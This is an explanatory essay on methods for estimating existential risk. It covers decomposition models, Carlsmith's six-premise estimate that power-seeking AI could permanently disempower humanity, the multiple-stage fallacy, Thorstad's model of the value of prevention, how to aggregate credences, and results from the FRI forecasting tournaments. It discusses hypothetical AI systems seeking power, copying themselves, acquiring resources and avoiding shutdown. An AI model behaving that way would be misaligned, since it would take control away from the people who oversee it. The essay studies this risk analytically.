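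6. Calculate. The best guesses give 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2%. The lowest figures give 0.1% and the highest about 14%.
7. Compare the result with the intuition. A biologist who felt that such a pandemic was more likely than not now has two answers that can't both be right.
8. Revise whichever is less well supported.

People can get the last step wrong by always trusting the calculation or always trusting the feeling. The model in this example is flawed because it allows for only one escape. If ten viruses escape before 2050, and each has a 2.5% chance of spreading and killing a million people, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. The feeling that it was only a matter of time reflected the possibility of several escapes, which the model left out. But if the biologist traces the feeling to a film, and has good reason to expect only one escape, then 2% is the better answer.

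### Double crux

CFAR taught a technique called double crux, which two people who disagree can use for the third step. A crux is a belief that someone's conclusion depends on, so if they changed their mind about the belief, they would also change the conclusion. A double crux is a belief that the two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. To find one, each person says what would change their mind, and they look for a match. If the match is too vague to check, they repeat the exercise on it until they reach something they can investigate.

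The sewage laboratories that the foundation wants to fund would be worth +100 if they work as intended and −300 if they mainly help attackers. One trustee puts the chance that they mainly help attackers at 10%, and so values the plan at 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = +60. Another puts it at 60%, and so values the plan at −140. Neither would switch sides over whether mayors will read the laboratories' reports. But either would switch if they changed their mind about whether an attacker could learn from the published results which pathogens go unnoticed, and the foundation can pay a microbiologist to investigate that question.

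Two people who disagree may have no double crux to find if one of them thinks in Karnofsky's cluster style, because that person has many weak reasons for a view and losing any one of them changes little. They can instead each write down a model with the same steps, then put one person's numbers into the other's model one at a time and see which substitution moves the answer most. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from two opposed camps, one that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and another that put it at 0.12%.

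### Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI

The best-known model of this kind is by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first released in April 2021), Carlsmith asked how likely AI systems were to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking, and that make plans based on a realistic understanding of what power would let them do. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

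| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
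| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith explained what could make each premise false. For example, developers might remove most of the dangerous tendencies by selecting strongly against them during training. He expected smaller failures to give warning before any system did a trillion dollars of damage. That is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so people might still regain control at that point.

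The product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. Using low and high figures for the premises gave answers from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and what he had recently been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to above 10%. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2021 and the first premise needs a new estimate.

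Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own numbers. Twelve published reviews gave totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%, even though the reviewers had all read the same report. The individual steps are still informative because they show where the reviewers disagreed. Ben Garfinkel's total was 0.4% and Eli Lifland's was 30%, about 74 times as high. Their figures for incentives were close (80% and 90%), but their figures for the difficulty of building systems that don't seek power were 15% and 75%. That difference alone accounts for a factor of five, so this premise would be the most useful one for them to discuss.

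### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some reviewers thought the method itself had lowered the estimate. Yudkowsky had already named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages that have to happen before an event, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. They could get a small number this way for almost any event.

Yudkowsky's example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50% chance of passing each one, and put his chance of winning at 2%. By the following March Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of passing the last two at 74%, while Silver's figures implied 25%. One surprising result can't show that a 2% forecast was wrong, and *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article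 on the objection, allows that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance. Silver's reasoning was weaker in implying that a candidate who had just passed four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the next two.

Yudkowsky identifies three errors. First, people don't adjust the probabilities of later steps enough for the success of earlier ones. For example, the programmer Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics would work by multiplying the probabilities of many steps. A commenter pointed out that if the early steps went well, against the odds, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become large and successful, which would also make the later steps more likely. Second, people overlook other routes to the same result. Third, they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. If an event needs ten steps and each has a 95% chance, it happens 60% of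 the time. Someone who thinks it overconfident to go above 80% for any step will calculate 11%, and so be too confident that the event won't happen.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, made the objection directly in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the three premises of a shorter version of the argument, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was too low, partly because he had probably not corrected enough for the fallacy. Lifland complained in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the premises describe how to avoid a catastrophe, when it might be better to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The choice matters a lot, because caution about the probability of each step lowers the estimate for whichever outcome the steps lead to. If reaching the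 safe state takes five achievements and each has an 80% chance, humanity gets there only 33% of the time.

Multiplying the probabilities is itself correct. The probability that A, B and C all happen always equals P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), so any error must lie in the numbers or in the choice of steps. Kaufman replied that his estimates had been conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy. One commenter who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a research project on forecasting, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. This is only one person's memory, but it is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way.

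In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim undivided can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. Yudkowsky's own 2008 chapter supports this point, warning that people overestimate the chance that every event in a series of likely events will happen. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests a connection between the two errors. In ordinary life, getting past one obstacle is often evidence that one will get past the next, which may be why people don't multiply even when the events are independent.

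The same criticism applies to arguments for alarming conclusions. In *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a fictional dialogue, a pessimist argues that two dozen things will change when AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that people cannot prepare for them all. The optimist asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy again. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which someone can make an event look likely by listing many separate ways it could happen. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a total probability of 65%, but if the true chance for each route is 2%, the total should be 18%.

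Carlsmith tested his own estimate by compressing the six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. This is a weak test, as he acknowledged, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. A better test is to estimate the total before seeing the steps, or to ask someone else to. One reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave an overall figure of 65%, although his six probabilities multiply to 44%. Someone who finds such a gap can ask whether there is another route to the catastrophe or whether the probability of one of the steps is too low, though the gap alone doesn't show which figure is wrong.

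### Experiments on splitting up an estimate

Psychologists have tested whether people estimate better when they split a question into parts, mostly using quantities the experimenters could look up. In 1975 Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon found that splitting helped, especially when people knew little about the subject. In *Judgmental decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed earlier results and ran new experiments, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates. Splitting a question into factors to multiply improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. For more familiar quantities, it often made the estimates worse.

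Few people have a feel for a number in the hundreds of millions, but many can estimate a population and how much each person uses, so splitting the question can help. When someone already has a reasonable idea of the answer, splitting the question just adds more chances for error.

Existential risks are unfamiliar, which favours splitting an estimate into parts. But nobody can look up the parts either, and it is easier to estimate how many people live in a country than how likely a government is to ignore a warning. In 1993, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin found no clear improvement in the accuracy or calibration of probability distributions from splitting. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of why a car might fail to start, with some major causes left out. People assigned far too little of the missing probability to "all other problems". Whoever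 builds a model is therefore likely to underestimate what it omits, and should ask someone else to look for missing routes to catastrophe before anyone estimates the steps.

### Thorstad's model of the value of prevention

A model can also be used to test whether an intuition follows from the assumptions people usually give for it. Many people find it obvious that reducing the risk of extinction is more valuable when the risk is higher. The philosopher David Thorstad examines this intuition in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), using a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. He starts by assuming that every century humanity survives has the same value v, that every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and that nothing of value happens after extinction.

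Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, the next two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, this is 4v, or four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it is 999v.

Now suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If it survives, it gets this century's value plus a future that looks the same as before:

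v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.

The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on the risk r. For example, halving a 20% risk saves humanity in 10% of cases, and the future saved is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.5v, or half a century's value. Halving a 2% risk yields the same gain, because it saves humanity in only 1% of cases but the future saved is worth 50v.

A high risk makes this century's danger more pressing, but it also means that humanity will probably go extinct in a later century even if it survives this one. Reducing this century's risk by a given number of percentage points is therefore less valuable when the risk is higher. A reduction of one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

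The gain from reducing this century's risk can never exceed v, the value of a century of human life. A 10% reduction would still be worth a great deal, a tenth of v. But much of the case for work on existential risk depends on tiny reductions having enormous value, and in this model they do not. If eight billion people are alive throughout, a century contains 800 billion years of human life, so lowering the risk by one trillionth of its level is worth less than one year of one person's life. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

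Relaxing the assumptions changes the size of the gain, but often means that pessimism gives even less reason to value reducing risk. If each century is worth more than the last by a constant amount, reducing this century's risk by 10% is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% per century and 50v when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5v and 49,950v. Thorstad also finds that, at a risk of 20%, an action that reduces the risk in every future century by 10% is worth only five-ninths of v.

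The best reply is that the risk won't stay constant. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is in danger now because its technology has grown faster than its ability to manage it, but will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. If the danger lasts N centuries and the risk then falls to a much lower level, the gain from reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is

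fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × (the value of the safe future).

The first part is at most v. The second can be enormous, because the safe future may last a very long time. The table shows the gain this formula gives for a 10% reduction when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
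|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |

Prevention therefore has enormous value only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Under the formula, the original intuition is right if the danger ends with this century (N = 1), because the gain is then proportional to r and doubling the risk doubles the value of prevention. If the danger lasts two centuries, the large second part of the gain grows with the risk only up to 50% per century, and if it lasts ten, only up to 10%. People who find the intuition obvious may be tacitly assuming that there is only one crisis to get through.

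Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, and in a later version of the argument, *High risk, low reward*, calls it a questionable empirical assumption. But even an improbable hypothesis can affect the decision. Suppose someone gives a credence of 1% to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, and 99% to a constant risk of 20%. A 10% reduction is then worth 0.01 × 160v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 1.7v, which is 17 times as much as in the constant-risk model. The counter-argument is that even a credence of 1% needs evidence. Anyone can think of a hypothesis with enormous stakes and call 1% a modest figure, and a very low risk lasting for thousands of centuries is a strong claim. The dispute has moved from how much danger there is now to what would make humanity safe afterwards and keep it safe, which is progress because people can look for evidence on that question.

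### When the argument itself may be wrong

Models also go wrong in ways that their authors haven't thought of. This matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

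P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report calculates a risk of one in a billion. If there is a 0.1% chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk would be one in 10,000 if it were, the total is

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

or one in ten million. That is a hundred times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

A 0.1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals estimating that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

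"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws into three kinds: the theory may be inadequate, the model may apply it badly, or somebody may make a mistake in the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left a reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Checking only the arithmetic would not have caught the first two mistakes.

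Ord and colleagues' main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. An influential safety analysis for an American collider put the risk of a runaway conversion of the planet into "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far greater than the calculated risk. The analysis was in fact flawed because it relied partly on the Earth's having survived natural collisions for billions of years, and people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation gave an even lower risk, under one in a trillion per year, but the flaw could just as well have hidden a danger.

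Some physicists have given much smaller figures. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which discusses how courts should treat such experiments, Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence. The figure may follow correctly from the theory, but it can't be anyone's reasonable credence in a disaster.

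The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. In the example above, one in 10,000 was an assumption. If it were one in ten, the total risk would be one in 10,000, and if it were one in a million, the total would be only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes a case where doubt makes no difference. Somebody calculates the chance that Bob will win a lottery, then realises that the lottery may be fixed. But it is no more likely to be fixed in Bob's favour than in anyone else's, so his chance stays the same. Doubting an argument raises the estimated risk only if there is some reason to fear the outcome without the argument. There is no such reason to fear dropping a pencil, since not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world.

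The remedy is to add independent arguments. A 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would be unlikely to keep their electric charge, and that if both arguments failed, the survival of dense stars showed that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. The real chance would be higher, because arguments from the same physicists using the same theories are not fully independent. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to demonstrate the danger while another assesses it.

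The correction makes little difference to a figure like Carlsmith's 5%, which is already much larger than any plausible contribution from a hidden flaw in an argument for safety, but it greatly changes very low estimates. The reviewer Thorstad put the risk from power-seeking AI at 0.00002%. If there were a 5% chance that his reasons for confidence were mistaken, and the risk in that case were 2%, the total would be about 0.1%, or 5,000 times higher.

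People who apply the correction will worry most about the risks they understand least. Garfinkel argues that this has happened among people who work on existential risk. Climate researchers can use tested models and a record of past temperatures, whereas people estimating the risk from AI had to rely on analogies and abstract arguments. Someone might have a 10% credence that a new technology will lead to disaster, and think that understanding it better has a 90% chance of lowering their credence to 1% and a 10% chance of raising it to 91%. The weighted average of those outcomes is 10%, so they are right to stay at 10% until they understand the technology better. Garfinkel concludes that it can be reasonable to worry more about AI than about climate change, even while expecting most of the worry to turn out to be unnecessary.

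### The dispute over made-up numbers

Critics object that these calculations make guesses look more reliable than they are. The writer Nathan Robinson has dismissed the probabilities in arguments about long-term AI risk as made up and meaningless. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people can only make rough judgements about some claims about the far future, such as "possible" or "extremely likely". Carlsmith's mood could change his estimate tenfold, and he didn't think he had defined his premises precisely enough for a prediction market. But a reader who remembers only his 5% estimate may treat it like a measured accident rate.

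In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace how a failure could spread and which safeguards would have to fail, but they do not put numbers on these steps or estimate a probability of extinction. They say that each link needs its own evidence, and warn that multiplying factors such as capability and autonomy in a single calculation would obscure differences between the ways a catastrophe could happen. This approach is enough to find missing safeguards, but a government deciding whether to spend its next billion on AI or on pandemics also needs some way to compare the two risks.

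Carlsmith argues that a phrase like "significant risk" communicates less than a number and makes productive disagreement harder. Two people can both call a risk significant when one means 1% and the other 40%, and they may never discover that they disagree. No one can show that an unstated number is wrong, either. Lifland and Soares could criticise Carlsmith's estimate in detail because he had published each part of it. People who refuse to give a number still have to act, so their decisions will imply one, at least roughly.

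This argument supports writing numbers down more than it supports trusting them. Publishing a guess makes it easier to correct, but that helps only if somebody corrects it, and the 12 reviewers did not converge. Karnofsky's warning that people can often adjust such guesses until they get the answer they want also applies to models that state all their assumptions. To guard against this, modellers can record their best guesses before calculating, then report and explain any later changes.

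How precise a risk estimate needs to be depends on the threshold at which the decision would change. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 0.5%. Carlsmith's whole range of 1% to 40% is above that threshold, so arguing about whether the best guess is 5% or 10% would waste time. If a different precaution is worth taking only above 10%, the range extends to both sides of the threshold, and the central estimate shouldn't settle the matter. The modeller then has to narrow the range, which may be impossible, or look for a precaution worth taking at either end of it.

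## Checking an estimate against other people's forecasts

Someone who can't narrow the range of a model's estimates alone can consult other people's estimates, but then has to decide how far to move towards them. Suppose the biologist who worked out a 22% chance of a pandemic from a laboratory accident learns that five equally well-informed colleagues all put it at about 2%. A biologist who stays at 22% is assuming that all five have made a mistake, but moving to 2% means discarding a model that may include something they overlooked, such as the possibility of several escapes.

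### The case for epistemic modesty

Epistemic modesty means adjusting one's credences towards those of other people because they are reliable judges, whether or not one finds their arguments convincing. The biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis argues for a strong version in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He holds that people should give their own view no more weight than that of any other equally reliable person.

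The main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about a particular tree. Adam is 80% confident that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. A bystander who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either of them and would do best to say 60%. Adam knows everything the bystander knows about their reliability, so he should say 60% too. He may still find the shape of the leaves convincing, but his 80% already takes the leaves into account, so moving back towards 80% would count them twice.

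Averaging also cancels out errors. If people's guesses scatter randomly around the truth, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses, so the average of 100 guesses is about ten times as accurate as a single guess.

Lewis is especially wary of arguments that seem to settle a question at once. A student on an introductory economics course may learn a simple argument against the minimum wage and think it decisive. Economists all know that argument and still disagree about the minimum wage, so they probably know other things the student doesn't. An argument the experts haven't heard might deserve more weight, and one can find out by publishing it and seeing whether they change their minds.

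Mavericks have sometimes been right when the experts were wrong. Lewis replies that mavericks are wrong more often, and that even the most successful contrarians seem to be wrong about most of their bold claims, though this is based on impression rather than a count.

Modesty is harder to practise when the experts are hard to identify. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether a vastly more powerful explosive was possible. Experts on explosives would mostly have said no, while the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. Anyone asking about extinction from AI has a similar choice between AI researchers, people with good forecasting records, and people who study existential risk full-time. The last group knows the arguments best, but many of them chose the work because they already found the arguments convincing. Choosing between these groups requires judgements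 about the subject itself, which modesty was meant to avoid.

### Shared sources and herding

Averaging works best when people make independent errors. If every pair of people in a group of n has errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. People who study existential risk read many of the same reports and often know each other, so their agreement may be much weaker evidence than their numbers suggest.

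Deference makes the problem worse. Suppose Beatrice moves to 60% and Adam stays at 80%. Charlie, whose own view is 40%, averages the three figures and gets 60%. This is higher than the 53% average of their original views because Charlie has unknowingly counted Adam's view one and a half times. A reader commenting on Lewis's essay described an unpublished simulation in which members of a crowd guess a cow's weight one after another. The more each person deferred to the average so far, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. For example, if everyone after the first gives equal weight to that average and to their own observation, the first person's observation accounts for 35% of the average of ten guesses, instead of 10%.

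If everyone deferred to others, there would also be nobody examining the arguments. To avoid both problems, Lewis proposes keeping two credences: one "by my lights", based on a person's own reading of the evidence, and one "all things considered", which also takes account of everyone else's. People should usually publish the first, so that others can average it without double counting, and rely on the second themselves. A researcher can then spend years developing a theory while thinking it is probably wrong. Surveyors who ask only for "your probability" can't tell which credence they have collected.

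The objections weaken the case for modesty about existential risk, where there are few independent judges and almost no feedback to show which are reliable. But the lack of feedback is equally a reason to distrust one's own model. The biologist in the opening example should probably move most of the way towards 2% if the five colleagues had considered repeated escapes, but move much less if they had all taken the figure from one report.

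### How to average credences

Suppose three people put the chance of some catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is

(1% + 10% + 50%) / 3 = 20.3%.

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so here they are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. The geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

(1/99 × 1/9 × 1)^(1/3) = (1/891)^(1/3) ≈ 0.104.

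Converting back to a probability gives 0.104/1.104, or about 9.4%. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 10%, whether to take it depends on the method used.

The arithmetic mean is appropriate if one of the three people has the right probability and we have no idea which. The geometric mean of odds is appropriate if the three credences are noisy readings of the same evidence, with errors that tend to cancel out when we measure them as ratios of odds.

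The methods differ most in how they treat very small numbers. If the most optimistic person says 0.001% instead of 1%, the arithmetic mean only falls from 20.3% to 20.0%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 9.4% to 1.0%. One overconfident optimist can dominate the geometric mean, and a single credence of zero forces it to zero. The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, because one alarmed person can keep it high even when many careful people have found the risk to be tiny.

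The geometric method does handle new evidence more consistently. Suppose all three people learn something that is twice as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Everyone's odds double, and so does the geometric mean. With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on the order. Updating each credence and then averaging gives 28.9%, while averaging first and then updating gives 33.8%.

Neither method is right if the three people have separate evidence. Suppose they all started at 1%. One found nothing and stayed there, another found evidence that multiplied the odds by 11 and moved to 10%, and the third found unrelated evidence that multiplied the odds by 99 and moved to 50%. Someone with all their evidence would multiply the original odds by both numbers and get 11 to 1, or 92%, which is far higher than any of their credences. If they had all started at 10% and ended at the same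 three credences, the combined evidence would give 8%. Researchers on the Good Judgment Project allowed for separate evidence by pushing average forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, but that would be a mistake if the forecasters had all read the same report. Publishing the individual credences and the reasons for them is therefore more useful than publishing only an average.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the largest attempt to collect estimates of existential risk. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, and the rest were mostly experts on particular risks, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

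*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a forecasting tournament with four stages. Participants forecast alone at first, then discussed the questions in teams and read other teams' reasoning. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so on long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This gave them a reason to take the questions seriously, but it rewarded knowledge of other people's opinions rather than knowledge of the risk.

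The institute published the results in 2023, in the report that accompanied *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. These were the median estimates:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

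The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to an agreed estimate. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that after months of discussion, the experts' median estimate for extinction was still six times the superforecasters'. If the two groups had regarded each other as equally reliable, then by Lewis's argument, they should have met at about 2.5% to 3.5%, depending on the method of averaging. The superforecasters' excuse for not moving was that the experts had no comparable forecasting record, and the experts' was that most of the superforecasters had never studied these risks closely.

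In 2023, the institute then ran a smaller adversarial collaboration between two camps with opposing views on AI risk. The participants spent eight weeks reading, discussing and looking for cruxes. The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The best crux that would resolve by 2030 was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

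The groups' forecasts were closer on a longer timescale. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI at about 30%, and the worried group at about 40%. The two groups disagreed mainly about how soon AI would become powerful enough to be dangerous and whether society would have time to respond.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports how participants did on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened.

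| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were clearly more accurate about AI progress. The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are not independent. If we treat them as a single test and use the averages, someone who began with no opinion on which group better understood the pace of AI should now be about 72% confident that the experts did (24.6/(24.6 + 9.7)).

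The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. They may tend to expect fast technological progress even where it is slow.

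Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but did not beat simply predicting that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation. This is good evidence for combining forecasts, at least on questions that resolve within three years.

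The researchers also compared each person's short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. With only 38 resolved questions, luck strongly affects individual scores and could hide a moderate relationship. Still, these scores don't show whether the optimists or the pessimists were right.

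The results on AI are relevant to only part of an argument for extinction risk. In a model like Carlsmith's, faster progress mainly raises the probability of the first premise, that people can build powerful systems by a certain date. Suppose the superforecasters had assumed a 30% chance of such systems when they gave their 0.38% estimate, and they raised that chance to 90%. If nothing else changed, their estimate would triple to about 1.1%, still well below the experts' 3%. Faster progress also leaves less time to prepare, so the probabilities of other premises should probably change too, but we can't determine by how much from the benchmark scores.

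### The expert surveys of 2025 and 2026

The institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year panel that regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. It announced the panel in *Introducing LEAP* (November 2025). An early mistake shows why the wording of such questions matters. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of events. Someone could be certain that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" and still think those panellists would be wrong. The institute revised its report.

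Superforecasters have since caught up with experts in how much they expect from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which both groups expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. Superforecasters had moved about twice as far. Their median date for AGI (here, AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a competitive cost) was 2047, while the experts' was 2050. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years before the experts did. Part of the disagreement in 2022 may therefore have been about how fast AI would progress, and events rather than arguments seem to have reduced it.

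The next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about harm in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything so large could happen. For a smaller AI-driven disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050, superforecasters gave a higher chance than experts, 70% against 62%.

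These figures measure opinion more reliably than risk. The fivefold difference in estimated risk between slow and rapid progress is still useful because it identifies the pace of AI progress as something people can watch over the next few years. It doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by a factor of five, since whatever made progress slow might also affect the risk in other ways.

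### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI systems can now produce forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. ForecastBench, the institute's test, uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. In February the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the superforecaster benchmark in 2028.

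In the latest tournament run by Metaculus, a forecasting website, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap easily explained by chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. When the organisers combined all 274 AI systems instead of the best ten, the AI team lost by 12 points, so adding more forecasts to an average doesn't help if most of them are poor.

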